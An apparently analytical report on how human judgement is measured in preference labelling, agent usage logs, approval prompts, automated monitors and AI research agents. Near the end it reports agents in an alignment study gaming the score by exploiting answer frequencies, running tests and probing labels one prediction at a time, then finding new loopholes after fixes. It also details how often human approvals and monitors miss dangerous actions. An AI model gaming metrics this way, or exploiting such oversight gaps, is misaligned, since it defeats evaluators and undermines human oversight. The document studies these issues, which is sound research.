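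The calculation fails completely where people disagree because they have different values. Suppose 75.5% of people prefer blunt advice, 24.5% prefer gentle advice, and all of them are sure of their preference. Two people chosen at random will again agree 63% of the time, but neither has made a mistake. The formula still treats 0.80 bits of each label as noise, but those bits are now information about which kind of advice the rater prefers.

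Majority voting also has a different effect in each case. If raters make independent errors, taking the majority of five raises accuracy from 75.5% to about 90%. If they have different tastes, it mostly hides what the minority wants. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to take a majority vote. Asking the same raters again helps distinguish the two cases, because raters who err at random will sometimes contradict themselves, unlike those with settled preferences.

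### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters have no settled preference behind some of their labels, so those labels record neither an error nor a difference in values. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better, but are concerned about value judgements, such as whether a request is harmful.

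PRISM, one of their two datasets, contains people's scores for chatbot responses. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

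The researchers classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as having no underlying preference, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as measurement errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. The classification depends partly on whether they thought the content gave people any basis for a preference, so they could count an accidental click when judging a greeting as a missing preference. In response to a similar objection, they say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks.

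It is unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. The main results give 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%. An appendix gives 24,138 out of 43,933, or 55%, at the same threshold for similarity between prompts. The larger count seems to include different responses to similar prompts, which people could reasonably score differently.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. In three pairs of prompts that the researchers treated as equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. However, the raters may have seen a real difference between the two reactor prompts, since a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and the average ratings of these two differed by 15 points.

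The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers divided the raters at the median level of inconsistency, repeatedly drew groups of five from each half and from everyone, and called a prompt harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. An appendix reports reversals on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. It doesn't compare these counts with those from a randomly chosen half, so chance could explain some of the reversals on close cases.

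The researchers also used an unusual measure of inconsistency, which compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they would vary if the prompts were grouped at random. They did not ask these raters the same question twice. Someone who rates five prompts on self-harm at 95, 90, 95, 90 and 20 could score as inconsistent, even if the fifth prompt is harmless. The filter may therefore remove people who make fine distinctions as well as people who answer arbitrarily.

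The more consistent half also rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but if the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by only about half as much. Filtering would still make the standard of harm stricter, so a developer who uses it is partly choosing whose values count. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

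They propose giving raters some of the same items again to see whether their answers change. Repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeats would help show whether the labels measure anything stable. This is also relevant to debate, whose theorems assume a reliable judge.

### The rater's state of mind

Working conditions could also influence which answers raters choose. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. Such a shift in one direction would not cancel out over many labels, as random errors tend to.

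Suppose raters choose the more validating of two answers 48% of the time normally and 68% of the time under strain. If strained raters make 30% of the choices, the overall share rises to 54%, and the more validating answer becomes the majority choice. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the wrong result look more certain.

The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but reports no results. The most direct of its five predictions is that the preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content, and testing this requires records that only companies hold. The planned pilot study would compare three versions of one open model on 200 prompts to see whether the proposed measures of its style are reliable, but it would not test whether strain caused any differences. Existing evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety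 labellers, with much less from people who compare answers.

### Three roles an annotator can have

How to count a label depends on the annotator's role. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, and exercising authority.

In the first role, annotators answer as they think the designers would, and the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. The InstructGPT researchers described their own project this way, writing that they were "aligning to our preferences". The standard of what is good then comes from a small number of researchers, and a count of labels mostly measures how often other people applied it. A fair account of the labour would list the researchers' time on instructions and difficult cases separately. The annotators' work would still include interpretive judgement, since they have to guess what the designers would say about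 cases the instructions do not cover.

Annotators who supply evidence tell designers something new, such as whether a statement is true or whether most people would find it offensive. For questions of fact, the number of labels matters less than how accurate and independent they are, so the calculation in bits is most useful here. One specialist's label may be more informative than several guesses. For questions about public opinion, the sample has to represent the public, and disagreement is part of the result. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work in this category because the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

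Annotators with authority help decide how a system should behave because they represent other people, as legislators do. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no such authority, but that a randomly chosen, representative group might, if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. That authority would depend on how many people took part and how they were chosen, so a thousand labels from one person would not replace one label each from a thousand people. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, which is a very small group for this purpose.

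One objection is that annotators cannot have authority over a developer who hires them and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then do not interfere with them. The comparison holds only if the developer does not interfere either. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers would undermine the annotators' independence, although it makes sense when their role is to extend the designers' judgement.

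Real projects often leave the annotators' role unclear. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, their own views or the public's. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain low agreement, because different annotators will assume different roles. Developers can also misdescribe the role. If a company presents its annotators as independent judges but closely controls their answers, it may seem to have handed them responsibility that it still holds, and a few researchers' opinions may look like thousands of separate human judgements.

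Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. For example, a developer could ask specialists whether a medical answer is correct, a representative sample of the public whether it is offensive, and trained contractors whether it follows company policy. The developer would need to measure human input differently for each group: by accuracy for the specialists, by the number and selection of people for the public sample, and by the time spent writing and explaining the policy for the contractors.

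## What usage logs show about human supervision of agents

Annotators judge finished answers, but people who use an agent can also judge its work while it is running. Companies that provide agents record when users write instructions, approve actions and interrupt, so they have data on millions of real interactions. In one large sample, users of a coding agent made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. It is much harder to tell from these records how carefully users judged. When researchers planted a dangerous command among routine ones, 86% of paid testers approved it.

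Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, describing their own products and staff. AI models also did most of the classifying, because there are too many sessions for people to read, and the sessions are often too private.

### How long agents run and how often users step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two kinds of records. The first is logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is records from the API, the interface other businesses use to build Claude into their own products. In these, researchers could see only individual tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or sending an email.

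In Claude Code, the researchers measured the length of each turn, which begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model, so the researchers think growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product also contributed.

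They call turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because it depends on the model's speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn were spent entirely on generating output, this mode would cut it to 18 minutes without any change in what the user did.

The study also compared users with different amounts of experience. Under full auto-approval, Claude acts without asking permission for each step.

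| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the new users' apparent caution came from the default setting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

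Many interruptions had little to do with the quality of the work. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those proportions also hold for experienced users, they interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing context in about 3% of turns.

Claude also stops to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 13% of its stops, it asked about a vague or incomplete request, which calls for interpretive judgement from the user. In 35%, it offered a choice between approaches, which calls for evaluative judgement. But Claude had already decided which options to offer, and experiments on over-reliance suggest that people often miss errors in a model's proposals.

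Claude judged from the surrounding text that a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from the API. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because an agent is moderating that message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound, although customers may review an agent's work later, where the company cannot see them do so.

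The share of tool calls that are supervised can also differ greatly from the share of agents that are supervised. Suppose one coding agent makes 900 calls under supervision, and 100 email agents make one unsupervised call each. A person is involved in 90% of the calls but supervises only one of the 101 agents. The researchers acknowledge that their sample overrepresents long jobs like the coding agent's.

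People were less often involved in harder tasks, where there was more to judge, because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

### Who makes the decisions

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at the content of the work in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It attributed the decisions in three steps.

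1. A model reads the transcript and lists every meaningful decision in the session.
2. It sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. It attributes each decision to either Claude or the user, which gives the user's share of each kind.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In one of the study's examples, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python works with Claude on a script that reconciles accounts. Claude can write all the code, but the accountant decides what a correct result is by telling Claude which rules the script must enforce and noticing a month-end case that the script handles wrongly.

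This comes closer to measuring human judgement than counting turns or approvals does, but the percentages still depend on how finely the model divides the work. Suppose it lists ten execution decisions, two by the user and eight by Claude. If five of Claude's decisions were choices of file name and the model grouped them as one, Claude would have four decisions and the user's share would rise from 20% to 33% for the same work. A simple share also gives the choice of a file name the same weight as the choice of a database.

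Some decisions are hard to attribute to either Claude or the user. When Claude proposes a plan and the user replies "go ahead", the user may or may not have thought carefully about it, but the method has to assign the decision to one of them. The method also cannot detect judgements that don't appear in the transcript, such as when a user reads some code and finds it acceptable.

The classifiers are also difficult to check. The researchers report that the classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but say that sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. They also excluded sessions without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity, so the 70% estimate applies only to sessions in which a person was there to decide.

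Users who understood their task got more work from each prompt. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. A session counted as a verified success only if there was evidence, such as passing tests. After adjusting for differences in the kind and value of the work, 15% of novice sessions met this standard, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions at intermediate level or above.

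Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or the reverse, so the same exchange could affect both that rating and the verdict on the session. Even so, most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is enough to direct the agent well.

### Different answers to "how autonomous?"

The same session can look almost fully autonomous or barely autonomous, depending on the measure. Suppose a user writes four prompts and Claude takes ten actions after each, about the averages in the June study. Each turn lasts 45 seconds, the median from February. Assume also that the session takes 30 minutes, because the user reads and thinks between turns, and that it contains ten planning and ten execution decisions, divided between the user and Claude in the average proportions.

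| Measure | Calculation | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 3 of 30 minutes | 10% |
| Steps | 40 actions, against 4 prompts | 91% |
| Planning decisions | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Execution decisions | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| All decisions | 11 of 20 | 55% |

The example combines averages and a median from different samples, so it does not describe a real session. But the figure can move from 10% to 91% without any change in Claude's behaviour.

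The measures can also rank two sessions in opposite orders. Suppose one user writes a detailed specification, and the agent then works for 45 minutes and takes 100 actions. Another user types "make the page look better" ten times, and each time the agent works for 30 seconds and takes five actions. The first agent's turn is 90 times as long as each of the second's and includes 20 times as many actions. But if the first user settled nine of ten planning decisions and the second settled only two, the first agent made 10% of the planning decisions and the second made 80%.

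In the June data, both experts' prompts and handing the planning to Claude led to long chains of actions. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. A run may be equally long after a precise instruction or a vague one.

### How AI companies measure their own research

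OpenAI and Anthropic have applied similar measures to their own staff, whose work includes building the next models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by mid-August. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts this to 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day. The total adds together the hours of agents that run at the same time and does not mean researchers became 3.1 times as productive.

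The ratio implies that a researcher who spent all day supervising would have at most about 19 minutes for each hour of agent running time. It doesn't show how people used those minutes. Three agents that run for eight hours and twelve that run for two both add up to 24 agent-hours, but someone supervising the twelve has to follow four times as many tasks at once.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how difficult tasks were and whether agents succeeded. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is better evidence of human work than running time, but an intervention could be anything from supplying a missing password to rethinking an experiment. The figure leaves out failed tasks, so it does not show whether more supervision would have helped them succeed.

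OpenAI says that people there still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In its data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens (short pieces of text) that agents produced. That share is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because planning needs few words. If an agent recommends an experiment in 50 words and then writes 5,000 words of code for it, planning accounts for about 1% of its output even though the agent chose the experiment.

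The finding that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research comes from the company's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, which rates how much of each task Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Epoch AI had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and judged how far current AI systems automate each one.

| Level | Division of work |
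|---|---|
| AL0 | AI has no part in the task |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI assists a person |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5, "autonomous" | AI does the whole task |

Descriptions of AL5 differ slightly. Envisioning, a site that summarises Epoch's scale, describes AL5 as "little or no human involvement". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a stricter standard for the index, under which an AI system would find a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without any human involvement.

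In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none reached AL5. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. Claude therefore most often worked under close human direction.

Claude also supplied the ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and grouped them under 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Using a second model guards against some mistakes, but both models may have the same idea of what leading a task involves. Work records also omit anything people decided in conversation or in their heads.

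A scale with steps can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose Claude needs slightly too much direction on each of 100 tasks to count as leading them. If a small improvement moves 25 of them past that threshold, the share that Claude leads rises from 0% to 25%, though people may be doing nearly as much judging as before. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months probably reflects a real change, but it does not measure how much less judgement people supplied. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees' access, which might let them check the ratings.

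Another way to measure autonomy is to ask the people who work with the agents. Anthropic surveyed 16 staff for a February 2026 risk report in which it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, criticised the survey in May. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. The survey's title referred to a risk threshold, and a table in it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low estimates.

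Five people initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. Based on its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately estimate AI's effect on their own work. It recommends using neutral wording, surveying more people and letting them choose any percentage.

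METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of its own tests and the lack of any credible report of such automation after months of public use. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but requested no redactions. METR's more general objection was that research could speed up dramatically before AI automates all of it. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, people might still choose the direction of research, but the research would move much faster than before.

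### What an approval shows

Frequent permission prompts lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cited Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of these prompts, and argued that many approvals were not meaningful reviews. By August 2026, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%.

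A high approval rate does not by itself prove that reviewers are inattentive. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of all commands. To tell whether people are reviewing, an analyst has to know which commands they should have refused.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

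These figures give a rough idea of how much an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. Out of a million commands, they approve 969,030 safe ones and 864 dangerous ones. About 0.89 in 1,000 approved commands are therefore dangerous, which is only 11% lower than the rate before review. If people refuse 5% of dangerous commands, as they do late in a session, the reduction is about 2%.

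The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, or more careful, because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

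Anthropic's evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

People judge more actively when a request gives them something to evaluate. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of permission requests. At those rates, a user's yes-or-no answer carries, on average, at most 0.96 bits of information for a plan and at most 0.19 bits for a permission request. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and why, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a permission prompt may show a single technical command with little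 indication of its purpose.

Many users had stopped approving actions one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows certain commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Writing such a rule is a human judgement, but the user makes it once, before seeing the commands the rule will apply to.

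Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August, so an action taken without approval is no longer evidence that the user chose to trust the agent. The rise in auto-approval with experience that Anthropic measured in February would be much harder to interpret in newer logs.

### Trust or inattention

Few interventions may mean that an agent needs little correction or that nobody is checking it. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. For example, if the agent made six mistakes per session in August, staff would have intervened 5.4 times if they noticed 90% of the mistakes and intervened each time. If they were equally attentive in December, 3.3 interventions would mean that the agent made about 3.7 mistakes. But if the agent still made six, staff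 noticed only 55% of them.

Anthropic found that the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period. This makes the favourable explanation more likely, at least inside the company. But Claude classified the tasks by difficulty and success, so a mistake that neither the user nor Claude detected would count as a success with no intervention.

Interruption rates are similarly ambiguous. Interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns as users gain experience, which is evidence that some people still watch the agent after they stop approving each step. The increase doesn't show how often users failed to interrupt when they should have. A company could measure this directly by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, in realistic projects run by experienced users. It could then record how often they notice a flaw while the agent is running or when they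 review the result.

In its February study, Anthropic argued that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require people to approve every action. It advised governments against requiring such approvals, because they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The experiment with testers supports this advice, since most of the dangerous commands would have gone ahead under a rule that someone must click "approve", even though the records would have shown human involvement in every action.

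A user who can intervene may still fail to, because they have to notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm is done. Software suits this kind of supervision because people can run tests and review the code before release. The researchers say that the shift away from approving each step may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. About 0.8% of the API actions in their sample, or some 8,000 tool calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so intervening afterwards would be too late.

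Automated monitors at Anthropic also make many of the decisions about when to intervene. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. One monitor checks every action before it takes effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another examines the work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to a person.

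People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts through this process. Researchers also supervise their own agents, so 50 a week is not all the human review at the company. But if a researcher overlooks something, another person will probably see it only if a model has ranked it among the most urgent cases.

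## Audits and case reports of AI research systems

Some AI agents now do research, from proposing ideas to writing up results. Outsiders usually have to infer how much people helped from the developers' own publications. In one audit, people were involved at some point in 21 of 24 such systems. In two studies at Anthropic, agents chose almost all the methods themselves and outperformed human researchers on fixed metrics. But people chose the problems and the metrics, and in the first study they also had to discard results that agents obtained by cheating.

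### An audit of 24 systems

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what an outsider can check about AI research systems. They searched databases for work from 2023 to June 2026 and added a few older or related systems by hand. Of 125 records, they excluded 90, many of them off-topic, such as papers on self-driving cars. They coded 26 of the remaining 35 from the full text, and 24 of those 26 describe systems that someone could run.

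| What the developers disclosed | Systems out of 24 |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a person comes in | 21 |
| Code | 20 |
| Prompts | 17 |
| How they selected the results they report | 16 |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 |
| Any method of checking that results are new | 9 |

The 21 systems with a point of human input differ a lot in how much people do, but the audit counts each system once. A person gives The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers, a topic and a code template. With the chemistry agent ChemCrow, a person sets the topic and also takes part in each step.

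The other three run without people once someone starts them, but they are not necessarily the most capable, because a system can do without people more easily when its task is narrow. One of them, Proactive Reviewer, only reviews papers, and Ding and colleagues place it near the bottom of their autonomy scale.

Only nine of the 24 systems (38%) come with either a seed, which fixes a program's random choices so that others can repeat a run, or a trace, which is a log of what the agent did. Without a trace, outsiders cannot see how often someone corrected or restarted the agent, so for at least 15 systems they have to rely on the developers' account.

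Selecting results can also take a lot of judgement. If one in ten of a system's manuscripts is good, a batch of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one good manuscript, but someone still has to find it. A reader who sees only that manuscript might credit the system with work that a person did. Two-thirds of the developers say how many attempts they made and how they chose among them.

In 2025, Yamada, Lange and colleagues tested *The AI Scientist-v2* by submitting three of its papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. The system wrote the papers, but the researchers chose which ones to submit. One of the three received scores high enough for acceptance.

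Nine of the 24 systems work in a closed loop, in which the results of one step determine the next. Ding and colleagues count a loop as externally validated only if an outside check, such as a physical measurement, decides how the system revises its hypothesis. Seven of the nine rely instead on an internal signal, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer. An eighth is Claw AI Lab, whose developers claim a closed loop but have not released material that shows how the feedback works.

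The only system with a validated loop is CAMEO, a 2020 materials-research platform that uses no language model. The researchers added CAMEO by hand as a contrast, so their database search found no validated loops. ChatBattery doesn't qualify, even though its final candidate material is made and tested in a laboratory, because the laboratory results don't guide the earlier steps.

A loop driven by an internal score needs no human judgement while it runs, but people have to decide beforehand that the score is a good measure of scientific progress and find out afterwards whether the result is true.

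Some of the audit's figures are more reliable than others. A second coder independently re-coded ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released materials, 60% each for novelty checks and disclosure of selection, and 50% for autonomy. With ten systems, a single disagreement changes a figure by ten points.

The second coder also read only abstracts, which rarely mention how developers selected their results, so missing information may explain some of the disagreement. The 90% is harder to explain, because abstracts rarely mention released code or traces either. Nobody re-coded the points of human entry, so the figure of 21 has no such check. Ding and colleagues describe the rates that depend most on interpretation as directional evidence. They did not test whether the released code runs.

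### Four meanings of "level 4"

Researchers may disagree about how autonomous a system is because a single level of autonomy combines several questions. The most important questions for human judgement are who chooses the problem, who does the work and who decides whether the results are valid.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, rates The AI Scientist at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 because people still have to verify its results and decide whether to accept them. Ding and colleagues rate the same system at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 because it feeds its results back into its next step.

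Two other groups designed scales for their own work. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, describe how they use agents in mathematics and machine learning. The ZGCM Team (2026), in *ZGCM-1*, rated the agents that helped build a language model. Level 4 means something different on each of the four scales.

| Scale | Who chooses the problem at level 4 | Who judges validity | Who does the work |
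|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | A person may set the topic | An internal score is enough | The system |
| *AutoResearch AI* | The system | The system, though people may audit it later | The system |
| Zimmer and colleagues | The researcher | The researcher | The agent |
| *ZGCM-1* | People set the objectives | Not specified | The system |

At level 4, the AI system does the work on all four scales, and the scales differ mainly in who judges validity. Readers can therefore infer little about human judgement from a claim that a system has reached "level 4" unless they know which scale is meant.

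At the top level described by Zimmer and colleagues, the researcher starts by providing a question, criteria for evaluating the results, and any earlier work. The agent asks about anything unclear and writes a plan, which the researcher approves. The agent may then run experiments for hours or days while the researcher occasionally checks on it and changes the priorities. At the end, the researcher checks that the results are correct and original and decides which are worth publishing.

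The longest session ran for over 20 hours without human intervention, though the agent may not have been working all that time. A screenshot taken more than eight and a half hours into another session shows the agent idle, waiting for experiments to finish.

### Ratings within one project

Autonomy can also vary between tasks in a single project. The ZGCM Team trained a language model with about seven billion parameters, using agents at every stage. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on the team's five-level scale, and the team then agreed on a level for each kind.

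Running and monitoring experiments reached level 4, as did deployment. At this level, agents plan and carry out the work within goals set by people. Designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithms reached only level 2, where people specify the procedure and deal with exceptions, and no contributor rated either task above level 3. The other seven tasks were at level 3, and only one of the 99 ratings was a 5.

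Two examples suggest why the tasks differ. Agents sped up training considerably by studying and adjusting how the training program read data from storage, and an agent can measure that kind of improvement directly. When the team compared model designs, however, one had the lowest error score (1.92) and another was faster but scored 1.93. The team chose the faster one, but neither measurement could determine how much accuracy to give up for speed.

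Researchers also supplied judgement when building the team's automated tests, before agents used them. Language models suggested questions and wrote scoring programs, while researchers decided what each ability covered and which questions to include. The full set of 2,503 questions now takes two to three minutes to run.

The contributors rated their own work, and *ZGCM-1* describes the results as judgements rather than standardised measurements. The differences between tasks are probably more reliable than the absolute ratings, because a general tendency to overrate the agents would have raised the ratings for every task.

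### Nine agents and one alignment problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem is how to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The weak model stands in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves.

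Let W be the weak model's accuracy and C the accuracy the strong model reaches with correct labels. If a new method gives the strong model an accuracy of S, the performance gap recovered is

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

For example, if W is 60% and C is 80%, a method that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

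The comparison favoured the agents, which could invent methods while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing agents' ideas on new datasets.

They tested two of the ideas on mathematics and coding. The best scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. They also tried one idea with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, and it brought no measurable improvement.

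Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the method tested in production was the agents' most effective. But Wen and colleagues report a PGR of 0.78 for that method and 0.93 for another, so the production test did not use the agents' best work.

People shaped the result by choosing the problem, models and datasets. They deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which Anthropic says most alignment problems lack. They also tried to remove patterns that would let an agent guess the labels.

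The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example has. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the two researchers had. A few phrases from people therefore seem to have had a large effect.

Within those directions, the agents decided which hypotheses to test, how to test them and what to try next. They performed worse when given a fixed sequence of steps. This fits the AutoResearchClaw experiment, in which guidance at every stage produced worse papers than guidance at a few well-chosen points.

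The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. In coding, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which worked. Agents also identified correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

Running a program to find out whether it worked was cheating here, though it is normally a good test, because the researchers wanted to study how well a weak model can supervise a strong one. The agents had scored well on the measure without serving its purpose, and recognising this took interpretive judgement. The researchers disqualified these entries and tried to close the loopholes, but the agents found new ones.

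Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the only meaningful role people played in this study was setting the direction, which leaves out the work of dealing with the cheating. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have, but do not say how many hours it took.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) handed most of the routine checking to models as well. It studied ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure, repeating the same cycle.

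1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it sees any result.
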